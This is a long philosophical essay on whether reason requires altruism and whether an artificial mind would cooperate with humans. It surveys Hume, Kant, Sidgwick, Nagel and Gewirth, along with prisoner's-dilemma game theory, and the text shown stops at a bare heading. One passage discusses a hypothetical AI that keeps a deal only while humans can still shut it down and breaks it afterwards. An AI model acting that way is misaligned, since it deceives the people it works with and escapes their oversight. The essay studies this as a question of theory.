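# Is altruism rational, and would an artificial mind choose to cooperate with humans?

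## What is being asked about altruism, cooperation and reason

Altruism, in the sense that most concerns moral philosophers, is acting for the good of others for their sake. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason supports it. Some think that anyone who reasons clearly enough will find grounds to care about other people, while others think that clear reasoning only helps people get what they already want. Work on artificial intelligence has added the question of whether reasoning very well would lead an artificial mind to cooperate with humans.

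### Altruism and cooperation

Altruism as a motive does not require sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a man too ill to use his theatre ticket, who rings the box office so that somebody else can have the seat. He acts purely for another person and gives up nothing. The motive also doesn't have to be the only one. A driver may slow down near playing children both because she cares about them and because she fears prosecution, and her caution still counts as altruistic. The harder case for a theory of rationality is an act that the agent expects to leave her worse off, which the same entry calls altruism in the strong sense.

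Biologists use the word differently. They call an animal's behaviour altruistic, whatever its motive, if it benefits others at a cost to the animal itself, with both measured in expected offspring. Sterile worker ants are the extreme case, since they spend their lives helping the queen reproduce, presumably without intending anything by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that neither kind of altruism implies the other. A kind act may not affect how many offspring anyone has, and a purely selfish act may greatly increase someone else's number of offspring. Evidence that altruism evolved in ants is therefore not evidence that ants care about each other.

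Cooperation is acting in a way that leaves all parties better off than if each pursued only its own gain. It doesn't require concern for others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Bill has a blue cap but would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would prefer a blue one. Swapping makes them both better off, and neither has to think about the other's happiness. Ordinary buying and selling works the same way, so an AI that traded honestly with people would be cooperating with them even if it didn't care about them.

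Psychological egoism is the doctrine that all human action ultimately aims at the agent's own interest. If it is true, nobody is ever altruistic, and the question of whether altruism is rational doesn't arise. One armchair argument for egoism treats every desire as a kind of hunger. A hungry person wants food for the sake of feeling satisfied, and on this model a person who gives a present wants the recipient's pleasure for the sake of their own satisfaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a parent who provides for their children's prosperity long after the parent's death, when the parent will feel nothing. That seems a good reply to the armchair argument, although psychologists still dispute the experimental evidence. Egoism is also a claim only about human beings, so even if it were true, it would leave open what an artificial mind could want.

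### Reasoning about means and reasoning about ends

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one already has. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Jonathan Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for this person to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to take no steps toward quitting.

That definition doesn't specify which ends to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. His intention to press the button fits everything else he wants and believes. On a desire-based theory of reasons, people ought to do whatever best satisfies their strongest desires, so he ought to press it. Philosophers who hold a value-based theory can deny this, because they think some ends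 are worth pursuing and others are not, whatever anyone desires. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, ask whether the norms of practical reasoning offer "resources for critical reflection about our ends" or deal only with means.

The classic case for the narrower conception comes from David Hume's "Of the influencing motives of the will", in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason discovers what causes what, but the motive to act always comes from a passion, his word for desires and emotions. Learning that a cause and an effect are connected won't move someone who is indifferent to both. A passion can be called unreasonable only loosely, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or how to get what is desired. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. He added that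 it is also not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort. So on Hume's account, reason neither demands nor forbids altruism, and the same is true of selfishness.

Philosophers usually call the thesis that practical rationality is wholly instrumental "Humean", and its denial "Kantian", after Immanuel Kant. The labels are loose, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hume himself held the thesis in either of its two common forms.

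The question "Is altruism rational?" is ambiguous. If someone already cares about refugees, giving money to a charity that helps them effectively is instrumentally rational, and neither side disputes this. They disagree about whether reasoning could give an agent that started with no concern for others a reason to care about them.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation poses a separate problem, even for agents who always choose the best means to their ends. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two arrested accomplices, each of whom can go free by testifying against the other. Two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. To defect is to take the option that gains at the other player's expense.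 In the table, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, so game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The game is symmetrical, so Column reasons the same way. Both defect, and each gets 1 when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work.

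Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the idea for any number of players and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose at random among their options. In this game, a player can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting when the other cooperates, and from 0 to 1 by defecting when the other defects. Mutual defection is the only outcome where neither player can gain by switching alone, since whoever switches drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is therefore stable but not necessarily good for anyone, and Flood and Dresher seem to have valued their game because it cast doubt on the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

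They also had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the two did not always defect. Nash replied that this was no evidence about what would be rational in a single play, since players who will meet again can reward and punish each other.

### Why kindness does not remove the dilemma

The dilemma can trouble unselfish people too, because the numbers in the table stand for whatever a player cares about. Suppose Row is an aid worker who wants only to treat malaria patients, and Column is one who wants only to feed hungry families. Row's payoffs are then thousands of patients treated, and Column's are thousands of families fed. Neither wants anything for themselves, but the dominance argument still holds, because it doesn't involve comparing one player's payoff with the other's.

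Caring about the other player may not help either. In *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists*, Tilley (1999) describes a case in which Hester and Lester each give a weight of 0.45 to their own money and 0.55 to the other's satisfaction from money, which in this example equals the dollars received. Their two options can be read as accepting money and giving it away. If both accept, each receives $20. If only one gives, the other receives $40 and the giver nothing. If both give, each receives $19. When Lester accepts, Hester values accepting at 20 and giving at 22 (0.55 × 40). When Lester gives, she values accepting at 18 (0.45 × 40) and giving at 19. Giving is therefore better for her whatever Lester does, and the same holds for him. So both make the generous move, which here plays the role of defection, and reach an outcome each values at 19 instead of one each values at 20.

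If Hester and Lester weighted the two concerns exactly equally, they would rank every outcome in the same order, and no prisoner's dilemma could arise between them. Agreement about which outcomes are better removes the dilemma, but altruism guarantees such agreement only in special cases. Tilley called equal weighting a "very tenuous" remedy, because a small shift in the weights brings the dilemma back.

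Agents with nearly identical goals can do just as badly. In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagined two AI agents that each supply one part of a service and choose its quality on a scale from 0 to 100. The worse part determines the overall quality. Both agents care mainly about that overall quality, but each has a slight incentive to be the lower of the two. If both choose 100, each scores 111. An agent that drops to 90 scores 112, and its partner then does better by dropping to 80. The undercutting stops only when both choose 0 and score 11, about a tenth of what they could have had.

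### What kind of artificial mind

In this report, an artificial mind is a system that acts as if it pursues goals and can model other agents, which means it predicts what they will do and takes those predictions into account. A thermostat does not qualify, because it keeps a room warm without predicting what the people in it will do. This definition is based on behaviour, and Conitzer quotes a similar approach from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, in which outside observers set a standard of success and judge an agent by how well it performs.

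The dominance argument applies to any system that reliably picks the option with the higher payoff, whether or not it is conscious. Such a system "cares about humans" if its goals give weight to what humans want or need, even when helping them is of no further use to it. An AI is aligned if it has such goals and misaligned if it does not.

### Two questions with separate answers

Even if Hume was right that reason can't determine which ends to pursue, an AI might still cooperate with humans because it has something to gain from them, as Bill had from Rose, or because its developers succeeded in training it to care.

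Suppose instead that reason does require concern for others. An AI might recognise the requirement and fail to act on it. People often fail to do what they judge they should, like Wallace and Kiesewetter's example of the person who reads a mystery novel for another hour while judging that it is time to get back to work. An AI might also act on its concern for others and still not cooperate with humans, for example if it gave the interests of farm animals the same weight as those of the people who eat them. And two altruists can face a prisoner's dilemma, as Hester and Lester did.

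Another reason to keep the questions apart is that whether an AI would cooperate may well depend on its circumstances, while whether altruism is rational presumably does not change from one year to the next. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider an AI that makes a deal while humans can still shut it down and has no reason to honour it once they cannot. Its goals and the quality of its reasoning could be the same at both times.

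### Six views, and where they part

Six views connect reasoning with good treatment of others, or deny the connection.

- Kant held that reason itself requires concern for others, whatever an agent happens to want.
- The philosopher David Gauthier argued that cooperation serves each agent's own interest, so that even agents with no concern for one another have reason to accept limits on what they do.
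- Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, proposed that agents who reason alike should cooperate, since each can expect the others to reach the same conclusion.
- On a view that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has explored, an AI should treat humans well in case stronger minds exist and care how it behaves.
- The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that even an uncaring AI would gain from trade with humans, if the law let it own property and make contracts.
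- Yudkowsky and Soares trace human honour and kindness to the accidents of evolution, and expect an AI that came out of a different process to lack them however well it reasoned.

These views differ on three points. One is whether reasoning can change what an agent ultimately wants. Kant's view requires that it can, at least to some extent. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, gives grounds for doubting this. Gauthier, Hofstadter, and Salib and Goldstein can leave the question open, because their arguments are meant to apply to an agent whose goals do not change.

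Another question is whether cooperation lasts when one side no longer needs the other. This matters most for arguments from self-interest and trade, which give an AI a reason to cooperate only while humans have something to offer or withhold. Hofstadter's argument rests on similarity of reasoning, and Bostrom's on the possible existence of someone stronger than the AI, so neither depends in the same way on what humans can do for or to the AI.

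The remaining, empirical question is whether people and AI systems cooperate more when they reason more. Even if they do, that would not prove Kant right, since people who think longer might simply notice that cooperation benefits them. If they don't, that would challenge the view that better reasoning by itself leads to better treatment of others, though a defender could reply that the subjects had not reasoned well enough.

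## The view that reason itself requires concern for others

If Immanuel Kant was right, an agent who cared about nobody would be making a mistake in reasoning, however well it chose the means to its ends. Several later philosophers have tried to identify the mistake. Their arguments differ in how much they assume, but most have trouble showing that what matters to one agent gives another agent a reason.

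### Kant's universal law test

Kant used the word "maxim" for the principle on which a person acts. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that people should act only on maxims that they could at the same time will to be universal laws. His best-known example is a man who needs money and can borrow it only by promising to repay it, though he knows he won't be able to. His maxim is to make a false promise whenever he is short of money. To test it, he imagines a world in which everyone in need does the same, as if by a law of nature. Nobody in that world would believe a promise to repay, so making one would not get him the loan. He therefore cannot consistently will both his own plan and a law that everyone should follow it.

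The man's fault, for Kant, is that he relies on other people to keep a rule while making an exception for himself. This does not depend on the consequences, since Kant did not claim that one false promise would ruin lending, and the man may know that nobody will find out. Kant's account of what is wrong with cheating seems good, but a person could keep every promise and still never help anyone.

Kant's case for helping others concerns a prosperous man who sees people in hardship and decides neither to harm them nor to help them. Kant granted that a world full of such people could exist, but argued that the man could not will it, because he would sometimes need help himself and his own law would have deprived him of it. One objection is that somebody rich, healthy and proud might accept going without help. Kantians reply that no human being can be sure of managing without others, and that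 whoever wills an end must also will the means to it. This reply is plausible for humans, but it depends on their vulnerability and would not apply to an agent that was certain never to need help.

Kant had another argument that does not depend on vulnerability. He thought that each person necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself, not merely as a means to something else, and that every other rational being does so for the same reason. He concluded that rational beings must never treat one another merely as means. The argument starts from something an agent can't help thinking about itself and claims that the same must hold of others. Thomas Nagel and Alan Gewirth made similar arguments, and critics have mostly attacked that last step.

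### Sidgwick's two principles

Henry Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are self-evident in the way mathematical axioms are. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), he denied that "I ought to keep my promises" is one, because it seemed to him to need a justification. He thought he had found better candidates by considering how parts make up a whole.

The good of a single life is made up of goods that come at different times. A person may reasonably care less about a distant pleasure because it is uncertain, but not merely because it comes later. In the same way, the good of everyone together is made up of the goods of individuals. Sidgwick held that no individual's good matters more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He also found it evident that a rational being should aim at good generally and not only at one part of it. From these two claims he derived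 a principle of benevolence, which says that each person should give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, except where it is smaller, or harder to know or bring about. The exception allows people to concern themselves mainly with those close to them, whom they can help most effectively.

Sidgwick did not think this refuted rational egoism, the theory that each person's ultimate rational aim is their own greatest happiness. An egoist who says "my happiness is good from the point of view of the universe" has to admit that other people's happiness is good from there too, but an egoist doesn't have to say it. Sidgwick thought it contrary to common sense to deny that the distinction between individuals is "real and fundamental", and he did not see how anyone could prove that a person's ultimate aims should ignore it.

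Sidgwick accepted both principles. Scholars call this position the dualism of practical reason, which Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, defines as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". Utilitarianism is the theory that people ought to produce the greatest total happiness. The conflict would disappear if a God rewarded the dutiful, but Sidgwick found no self-evident assurance of that. In ordinary cases duty and self-interest agree, so reason supports both. Where they clash, he concluded, practical reason is "divided against itself" and stops being a motive on either side, so people act on whichever non-rational impulses are stronger. The first edition ended in near despair. According to *The sanctions of utilitarianism*, a paper on that edition's last chapter, Sidgwick wrote that without a solution the "Cosmos of Duty"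 is reduced to a chaos.

### Can evolution break the tie?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that the dualism can be resolved in favour of impartiality. They relied on an evolutionary debunking argument, which holds that if natural selection would have given people a belief whether or not it was true, then finding the belief obvious is poor evidence for it. Creatures that favoured themselves and their relatives left more descendants, so the feeling that one's own good comes first is open to this objection. They thought that universal benevolence is not, because natural selection would hardly favour equal concern for strangers. They suggested that people grasp it through a general capacity for reasoning, which helps them survive in other ways and also lets them do mathematics.

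Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objected that the argument undermines too much. The principle of benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, they need beliefs such as that pain is bad, and natural selection explains that belief well, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have been unlikely to survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits egoism, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, leaving an impartial agent with no basis for judging what is good for anyone. If that belief can be defended despite its origin, partiality may be defensible in a similar way. Kahane added that the argument may be aimed at the wrong view. Evolution plausibly favoured giving some priority to oneself and one's kin, whereas rational egoism is the more extreme claim that people have reason to promote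 only their own good. A thorough egoist might have done badly in small communities where everybody knew each other.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, made the same point about egoism and compared it to arithmetic. Being good at sums helps people survive, but that is no reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. He nevertheless now leans towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion, having once defended a dualism like Sidgwick's. He asked readers to imagine two planets. On one, rational beings let good things go to waste for no reason. On the other, they readily sacrifice their own good for others and give no weight to whose good it is. Crisp found it more doubtful that the wasteful beings were rational than that the unselfish ones were.

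The example is somewhat persuasive, but it shows less than Sidgwick needed, because one can agree that the unselfish beings are not irrational without concluding that a selfish being is. I also think anyone who relies on evolution alone to discredit egoism would find Kahane's dilemma hard to escape.

### Nagel on the future and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism*, Nagel (1970) tried to find a flaw in how egoists think about themselves. He began with prudence. Suppose someone is going to live in Italy next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian. That gives them a reason to take lessons now, even if they feel no desire to. A person who denied this because next year is not now would be treating the present as the only real time, when it is one time among others. Nagel concluded that the reasons people have at one time extend to other times.

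He then argued that selfishness involves the same failure with respect to persons. If my foot hurts, I think there is a reason to stop the pain. I can also think about the situation from outside, as one in which somebody's foot hurts and that person happens to be me. Nagel held that I should be able to make the same judgement from both standpoints, and that judging that there is a reason to do or want something includes accepting a justification for doing or wanting it. An egoist accepts the justification when the pain is "mine" but not when it is "somebody's". Nagel thought this amounted to a kind of solipsism, the belief that one's own mind is the only real one, because the egoist may sincerely say that other people exist but reasons about what to do as if they did not.

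Nagel connected this with the familiar question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Someone standing on another person's foot could answer that he would dislike it but that nobody is doing it to him. Nagel replied that the man would also resent it, thinking that his pain gave the other person a reason to move. If his pain would give someone else a reason to move, then the pain he is causing now gives him a reason to move.

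An egoist might avoid the charge by saying that each person has a reason to relieve their own pain. The egoist can apply this judgement to everybody, including themselves seen from outside, and still accept that other people's pain is fully real. Nagel would answer that the justification for acting is lost from the outside view, because there the egoist acknowledges that the person in pain has a reason but sees no reason why anyone else should want the pain to stop. That is true, but it only restates what egoism claims about reasons. Believing that others are equally real does not seem to settle whether their reasons are also reasons for me.

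The parallel with time is also imperfect. The person who will need Italian next year is the same person who takes the lessons, so prudence may depend on that identity rather than on the equal reality of all times. Derek Parfit weakened this objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that a person's identity over time consists only in the continuity and connectedness of their experiences. If he is right, the boundary between my future and other people's lives may be less deep than egoists assume. But Crisp pointed out that an egoist could accept Parfit's account and still hold that each person should make their own series of experiences go as well as possible.

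Nagel later gave up part of the argument. In 1970 he held that all genuine reasons are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for anybody and don't essentially refer to the person who has them. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he allowed that some reasons belong to particular people. Powell goes further in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* (2005) and contends that any argument of this kind must fail, but Thomas has tried to revive Nagel's in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*.

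### Gewirth's proof, step by step

Gewirth, an American philosopher, wanted a proof that would bind even an agent that never thought of itself as one agent among many. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he started from only the fact that an agent acts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* presents the reasoning from the agent's own point of view, roughly as follows.

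1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard my purpose as good. This means only that it is worth achieving by my own standards, which needn't be moral ones. A burglar regards a burglary as good in this sense.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever. Freedom is control over my behaviour by my own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health and food, and also the conditions for keeping and extending my abilities, such as not being a victim of theft and having some education.
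4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me, and I must have them.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
6. I therefore have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. The sufficient reason why I have these rights is that I am an agent with purposes to fulfil.
8. Every agent therefore has rights to freedom and well-being.

Gewirth called the result the Principle of Generic Consistency, according to which agents should respect the rights to freedom and well-being of everyone their actions affect, as well as their own. It also requires them to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, when they can do so without a comparable loss. The proof is meant to show that every agent must accept that agents have these rights or else contradict itself, not that agents actually have them.

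In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth argued that no agent can consistently deny having rights to freedom and well-being. An agent who denies having these rights must also deny that other people ought to leave its freedom and well-being alone. The agent must then accept that others may take them away, and hence that it is permissible for it not to have them. This contradicts the agent's existing view that it must have freedom and well-being.

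He used another contradiction to show that being an agent is enough to have the rights. If I claimed them only because I had some special quality, such as merit or belonging to a certain race, I would have to accept that without it I would lack them. But every agent must claim the rights whatever its other qualities, so I would be contradicting what I had already accepted.

### What a computer has checked

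In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (2018), the computer scientists Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. They first derived the claim that each agent, from its own standpoint, has a right to its freedom and well-being. In April 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must accept that every agent has this right. They were interested partly because András Kornai had proposed using Gewirth's principle as a constraint on artificial general intelligence.

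They needed a logic of obligation, and also a way to represent the word "I", since the proof is supposed to hold from each agent's point of view. To represent "I", they used the philosopher David Kaplan's logic, in which a sentence such as "I am here now" can be true whenever anyone utters it without being true in every possible situation.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that a standard laptop could verify the whole proof in under a second. The proof depends on premises about agents, goods and obligations, as well as the rules of the logic. The commentary in the proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, explains which premises they had to supply.

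| Premise, in plain words | Origin |
|---|---|
| Whatever purpose an agent acts on is good for that agent | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for an agent, so is anything the agent needs to achieve it | Gewirth |
| Every agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | Gewirth |
| Whoever is an agent is one essentially, and so counts as one from everybody's point of view | Formalisation |
| Having freedom and well-being is possible, and so is lacking them | Formalisation |
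| If something possible is necessarily good for some agent, it ought to be the case | Formalisation |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Formalisation, close to a passage in Gewirth |
| Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it cannot actually come about | Formalisation |

A right to freedom and well-being follows from these premises in a few steps. My freedom and well-being are necessarily good for me, so it ought to be the case that I have them. It therefore ought to be possible for me to have them. By the premise about interference, this is equivalent to saying that nobody ought to interfere with them, which is how the formalisation defines a right.

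The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. This is an advance on decades of informal argument, because critics can no longer say that no valid version of the proof exists. Another program found a model with a single individual in which all the premises are true together, so they don't contradict one another. That model can't show that the premises are true of a world in which agents compete.

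A machine can't check whether the premises are true, and the proof depends heavily on the ones that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added. Under one of these, if something is necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be the case, with no mention of who has a reason to bring it about. An egoist would reject this move from what is good for one agent to an obligation that isn't relative to any agent. *Theory GewirthArgument* describes the obligation as "instrumental" and the premise as the weakest that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller could find to complete the proof, and they restricted it to things that are good almost by definition. But since the premise already covers every agent's good, the later generalisation from "I" to "every agent" is a matter of pure logic.

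The premise about interference is also odd because, read literally, it implies that whenever someone cannot have well-being, somebody is interfering with it, even when the cause is an earthquake. A more careful definition might fix this. The premise about goodness and obligation is harder to fix, because it states the step that Gewirth's critics had always doubted.

### From "I need this" to "I have a right to it"

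The philosopher Martin Golding doubted that a purely self-interested agent has any use for the idea of a right. Such an agent wants its freedom and will defend it, but it need not think that anyone owes it anything. Golding also distinguished denying a claim from not making it. Gewirth's contradiction arises only if the agent says "it is permissible for others to interfere with me". An amoralist, who does not use moral ideas at all, could decline to say whether others may interfere.

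Gewirth replied that the right at this stage is prudential, not moral, because the agent bases the claim on its own needs. People speak of what someone ought to do for their own sake, so they should be able to speak of rights in the same way. People can also claim a right that others don't recognise, as slaves have done in claiming a right to freedom against masters who denied it.

He also argued that an amoralist can't avoid the word "ought". Suppose its life is in danger and only one action can save it. If it is rational at all, it will accept that it ought to take that action. It must then accept that it ought to be free to do so, and therefore that other people ought not to prevent it.

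The last inference is the doubtful one. A captured spy ought, for her own sake, to escape. She needs her guards not to stop her, and she may hope that they fall asleep, but she need not think that they ought to let her go or that they are making a mistake by locking the door. She could say that her interests require them to let her go, but this only means that she needs them to. The example of the slaves shows that a right can exist without agreement, but not that need alone creates one, since most people who accept the slaves' claim do so on moral grounds.

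Gewirth insisted that "must" and "may" both rest on the agent's own needs throughout his proof. On that reading the contradiction is real, but the "right" gives other people no reason to do anything. If the right is supposed to give them a reason, the amoralist can deny having that right and still want to be free.

### From "you must claim it" to "I must respect it"

Suppose Gewirth has shown that every agent must claim a prudential right. I claim one because of my needs, and consistency requires me to admit that your needs give you the same basis for claiming one. I can admit this without accepting that your needs give me a reason to act. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to protect his queen and still have a good reason to capture it.

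Gewirth would say that I have overlooked the reason I gave for my own claim. I said that others ought to leave me alone because I am an agent, and you are an agent too. This reply works if I originally claimed that being an agent gives everyone a reason not to interfere. If I claimed only that my agency gives *me* a reason to want non-interference, I have to grant only that your agency gives *you* a reason to want it. So the strength of this step depends on what "right" meant in the previous one. Bernard Williams made a related objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He argued that needing freedom does not commit me to making rules for everyone, as a legislator would.

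Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, replies to this kind of objection that reasons were never private. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, she describes Nagel's early view as the claim that whatever is good for me is also good absolutely. She prefers to say that people share reasons. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she imagines that you are tormenting a stranger who calls on you to stop. You can't hear the words as mere noise, because you understand the language. By understanding them, she argues, you acknowledge that the stranger's pain gives you some reason to stop, even if you decide to ignore it.

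That seems true to how decent people experience such an appeal, but I doubt it is true of understanding in general. A skilled torturer understands the victim's words and uses them as evidence that the method is working. Korsgaard could say that what is wrong with him is that he treats the words as information and not as a reason. But then a person can understand what someone says without sharing their reasons, and she needs a further argument that failing to share them is irrational.

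### Hume's objection and two replies

A different objection follows from David Hume's view that the motive to act always comes from a passion. If he is right, even a flawless proof that one ought to help others can't by itself make anyone help. Arithmetic lets a merchant work out what he owes, but it affects what he does only because he wants to settle his debts. Nor can reason oppose a passion by showing it to be false. In Hume's view, a passion such as anger doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall can't be.

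Nagel agreed that people who act intentionally always have a desire to do what they do, but he denied that the desire always comes first. Hunger simply arises, but someone who finds the refrigerator empty and wants to go shopping has that desire because of a reason. Nagel thought that recognising another person's need could produce a desire to help in the same way. On his account, someone may want to help simply because she has seen a reason to, so her desire doesn't show that she started with a sympathetic feeling.

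This shows that Hume's conclusion does not follow from the fact that a desire accompanies every action. Hume could answer that hunger lies behind the wish to go shopping, and that something similar must lie behind the wish to help. *Nagel's Internalism* raises the question of whether Nagel's account implicitly relies on mental events of that kind. A vivid awareness that other people are real can also lead either to kindness or to feeling invaded by others' needs and looking away.

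Korsgaard replied in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986) that even the reasoning about means that Humeans accept does not always move people. Someone may want to recover from an illness, know that the only way is to take some medicine, and still not take it because of depression or fear. Few would conclude that she had no reason to take it. Korsgaard inferred that a requirement of reason only has to be capable of moving people insofar as they are rational, so some people may be unmoved by it. The fact that selfish people ignore arguments for altruism therefore doesn't rule out that reason requires it.

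I think this reply succeeds against the quick version of Hume's objection, but it doesn't show that reason requires altruism. Humeans can say that the patient's reason to take the medicine gets its authority from her own wish to recover. They will ask what gives a requirement of altruism authority over someone who has no relevant wish. Korsgaard accepted that answering them takes an argument that there is such a requirement, which leads back to Kant, Nagel and Gewirth. Her reply also leaves open how often a sound argument would change what anyone does, which is a question for experiments.

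### The steps still in dispute

Few egoists deny that other people's pain is real, or that almost any project requires some freedom and well-being. Philosophers mainly dispute whether one agent's good gives every other agent a reason to act. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that a rational being should aim at the good of all, but did not think that this defeated the egoist. Nagel tried to derive the link between one agent's good and others' reasons from the equal reality of persons, and Gewirth from what an agent must claim for itself. The version of Gewirth's argument that Isabelle/HOL verified includes this link as a premise.

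Beyleveld defended Gewirth's proof in a book, *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), and blamed the resistance to it on misunderstandings of its method. In his article *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012), he still acknowledged "widespread scepticism". Crisp thinks that when philosophers of similar ability disagree this persistently, each should suspend judgement, even about views that still seem true to them.

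## The view that cooperation serves each agent's own interest

The argument from self-interest avoids the step that Kantians and egoists disagree about. An agent that sees no reason to care about anyone else may still do better by keeping its agreements. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of this argument in the seventeenth century, and David Gauthier gave perhaps the most careful modern one. If the argument works, it should apply to an artificial mind with almost any goals, as long as other agents can affect whether it achieves them.

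### Hobbes and the Foole

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), imagined people living without a government. He thought them roughly equal, because even the weakest "has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others. Everyone therefore has something to fear from everyone else, and all would be safer if they made and kept agreements, which he called covenants.

He then considered an objector he called the Foole, who says that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole argues that each person has to look after their own preservation, so it can't be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits them. The objection is hardest to answer when the other side has already done its part. Suppose two farmers agree to help each other with the harvest, and the first has just spent a week in the second's field. The second farmer now has his crop in, and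 would only lose a week by helping in return.

Hobbes replied that an action is reasonable if the agent could expect it to turn out well, not if it happens to do so. A man who cheats and gets away with it may have been lucky. Hobbes also argued that nobody can survive for long without allies. People who band together for defence will not knowingly accept a man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him. They might admit him by mistake, but he can't reasonably rely on that for his survival.

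Commentators still disagree about how this reply works. According to *Hobbes' Reply to the fool*, Hobbes was right to insist that keeping covenants is rational, but his arguments are unclear. The reply is strong when being found out means exile and probably death, but weaker when the gain is large and the chance of discovery tiny, since the Foole can then reasonably expect to profit from cheating. The reply also assumes that everyone needs allies, which follows from Hobbes's premise of rough equality and may not hold without it.

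### How much the future has to matter

Game theorists can calculate exactly how much future loss it takes to deter cheating. In a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting is always better. In a repeated game, the same two players might each follow a policy of permanent retaliation, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever.

The players may value later payoffs less than present ones. A discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a payoff one round later is worth now. It can also stand for the chance that there will be another round at all. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

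δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5, so a purely selfish player cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, so the same player defects, even though its goals and the quality of its reasoning have not changed.

The argument also holds only if the game has no known last round. If both players know which round is last, nothing can deter them from defecting in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

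### Stable, but not necessarily fair

The threat of permanent retaliation can support many arrangements besides full cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are patient enough, they can sustain in equilibrium any possible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than mutual defection would. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) point out in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that one player gets more than the other in most of these equilibria.

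For example, Column might cooperate in every round while Row defects in every second one. Row then averages 4 per round and Column averages 1.5. If Column defects, both players defect from then on, and Column gets only 1 per round. This arrangement is unfair, but with a discount factor of 0.85, neither player can gain by departing from it. Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

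The argument from self-interest can show that two selfish agents have reason to cooperate, but it is seriously limited because it can't show that they will succeed or divide the gains evenly. The outcome may depend on history, expectations, or which agent has more bargaining power.

### Axelrod's tournaments

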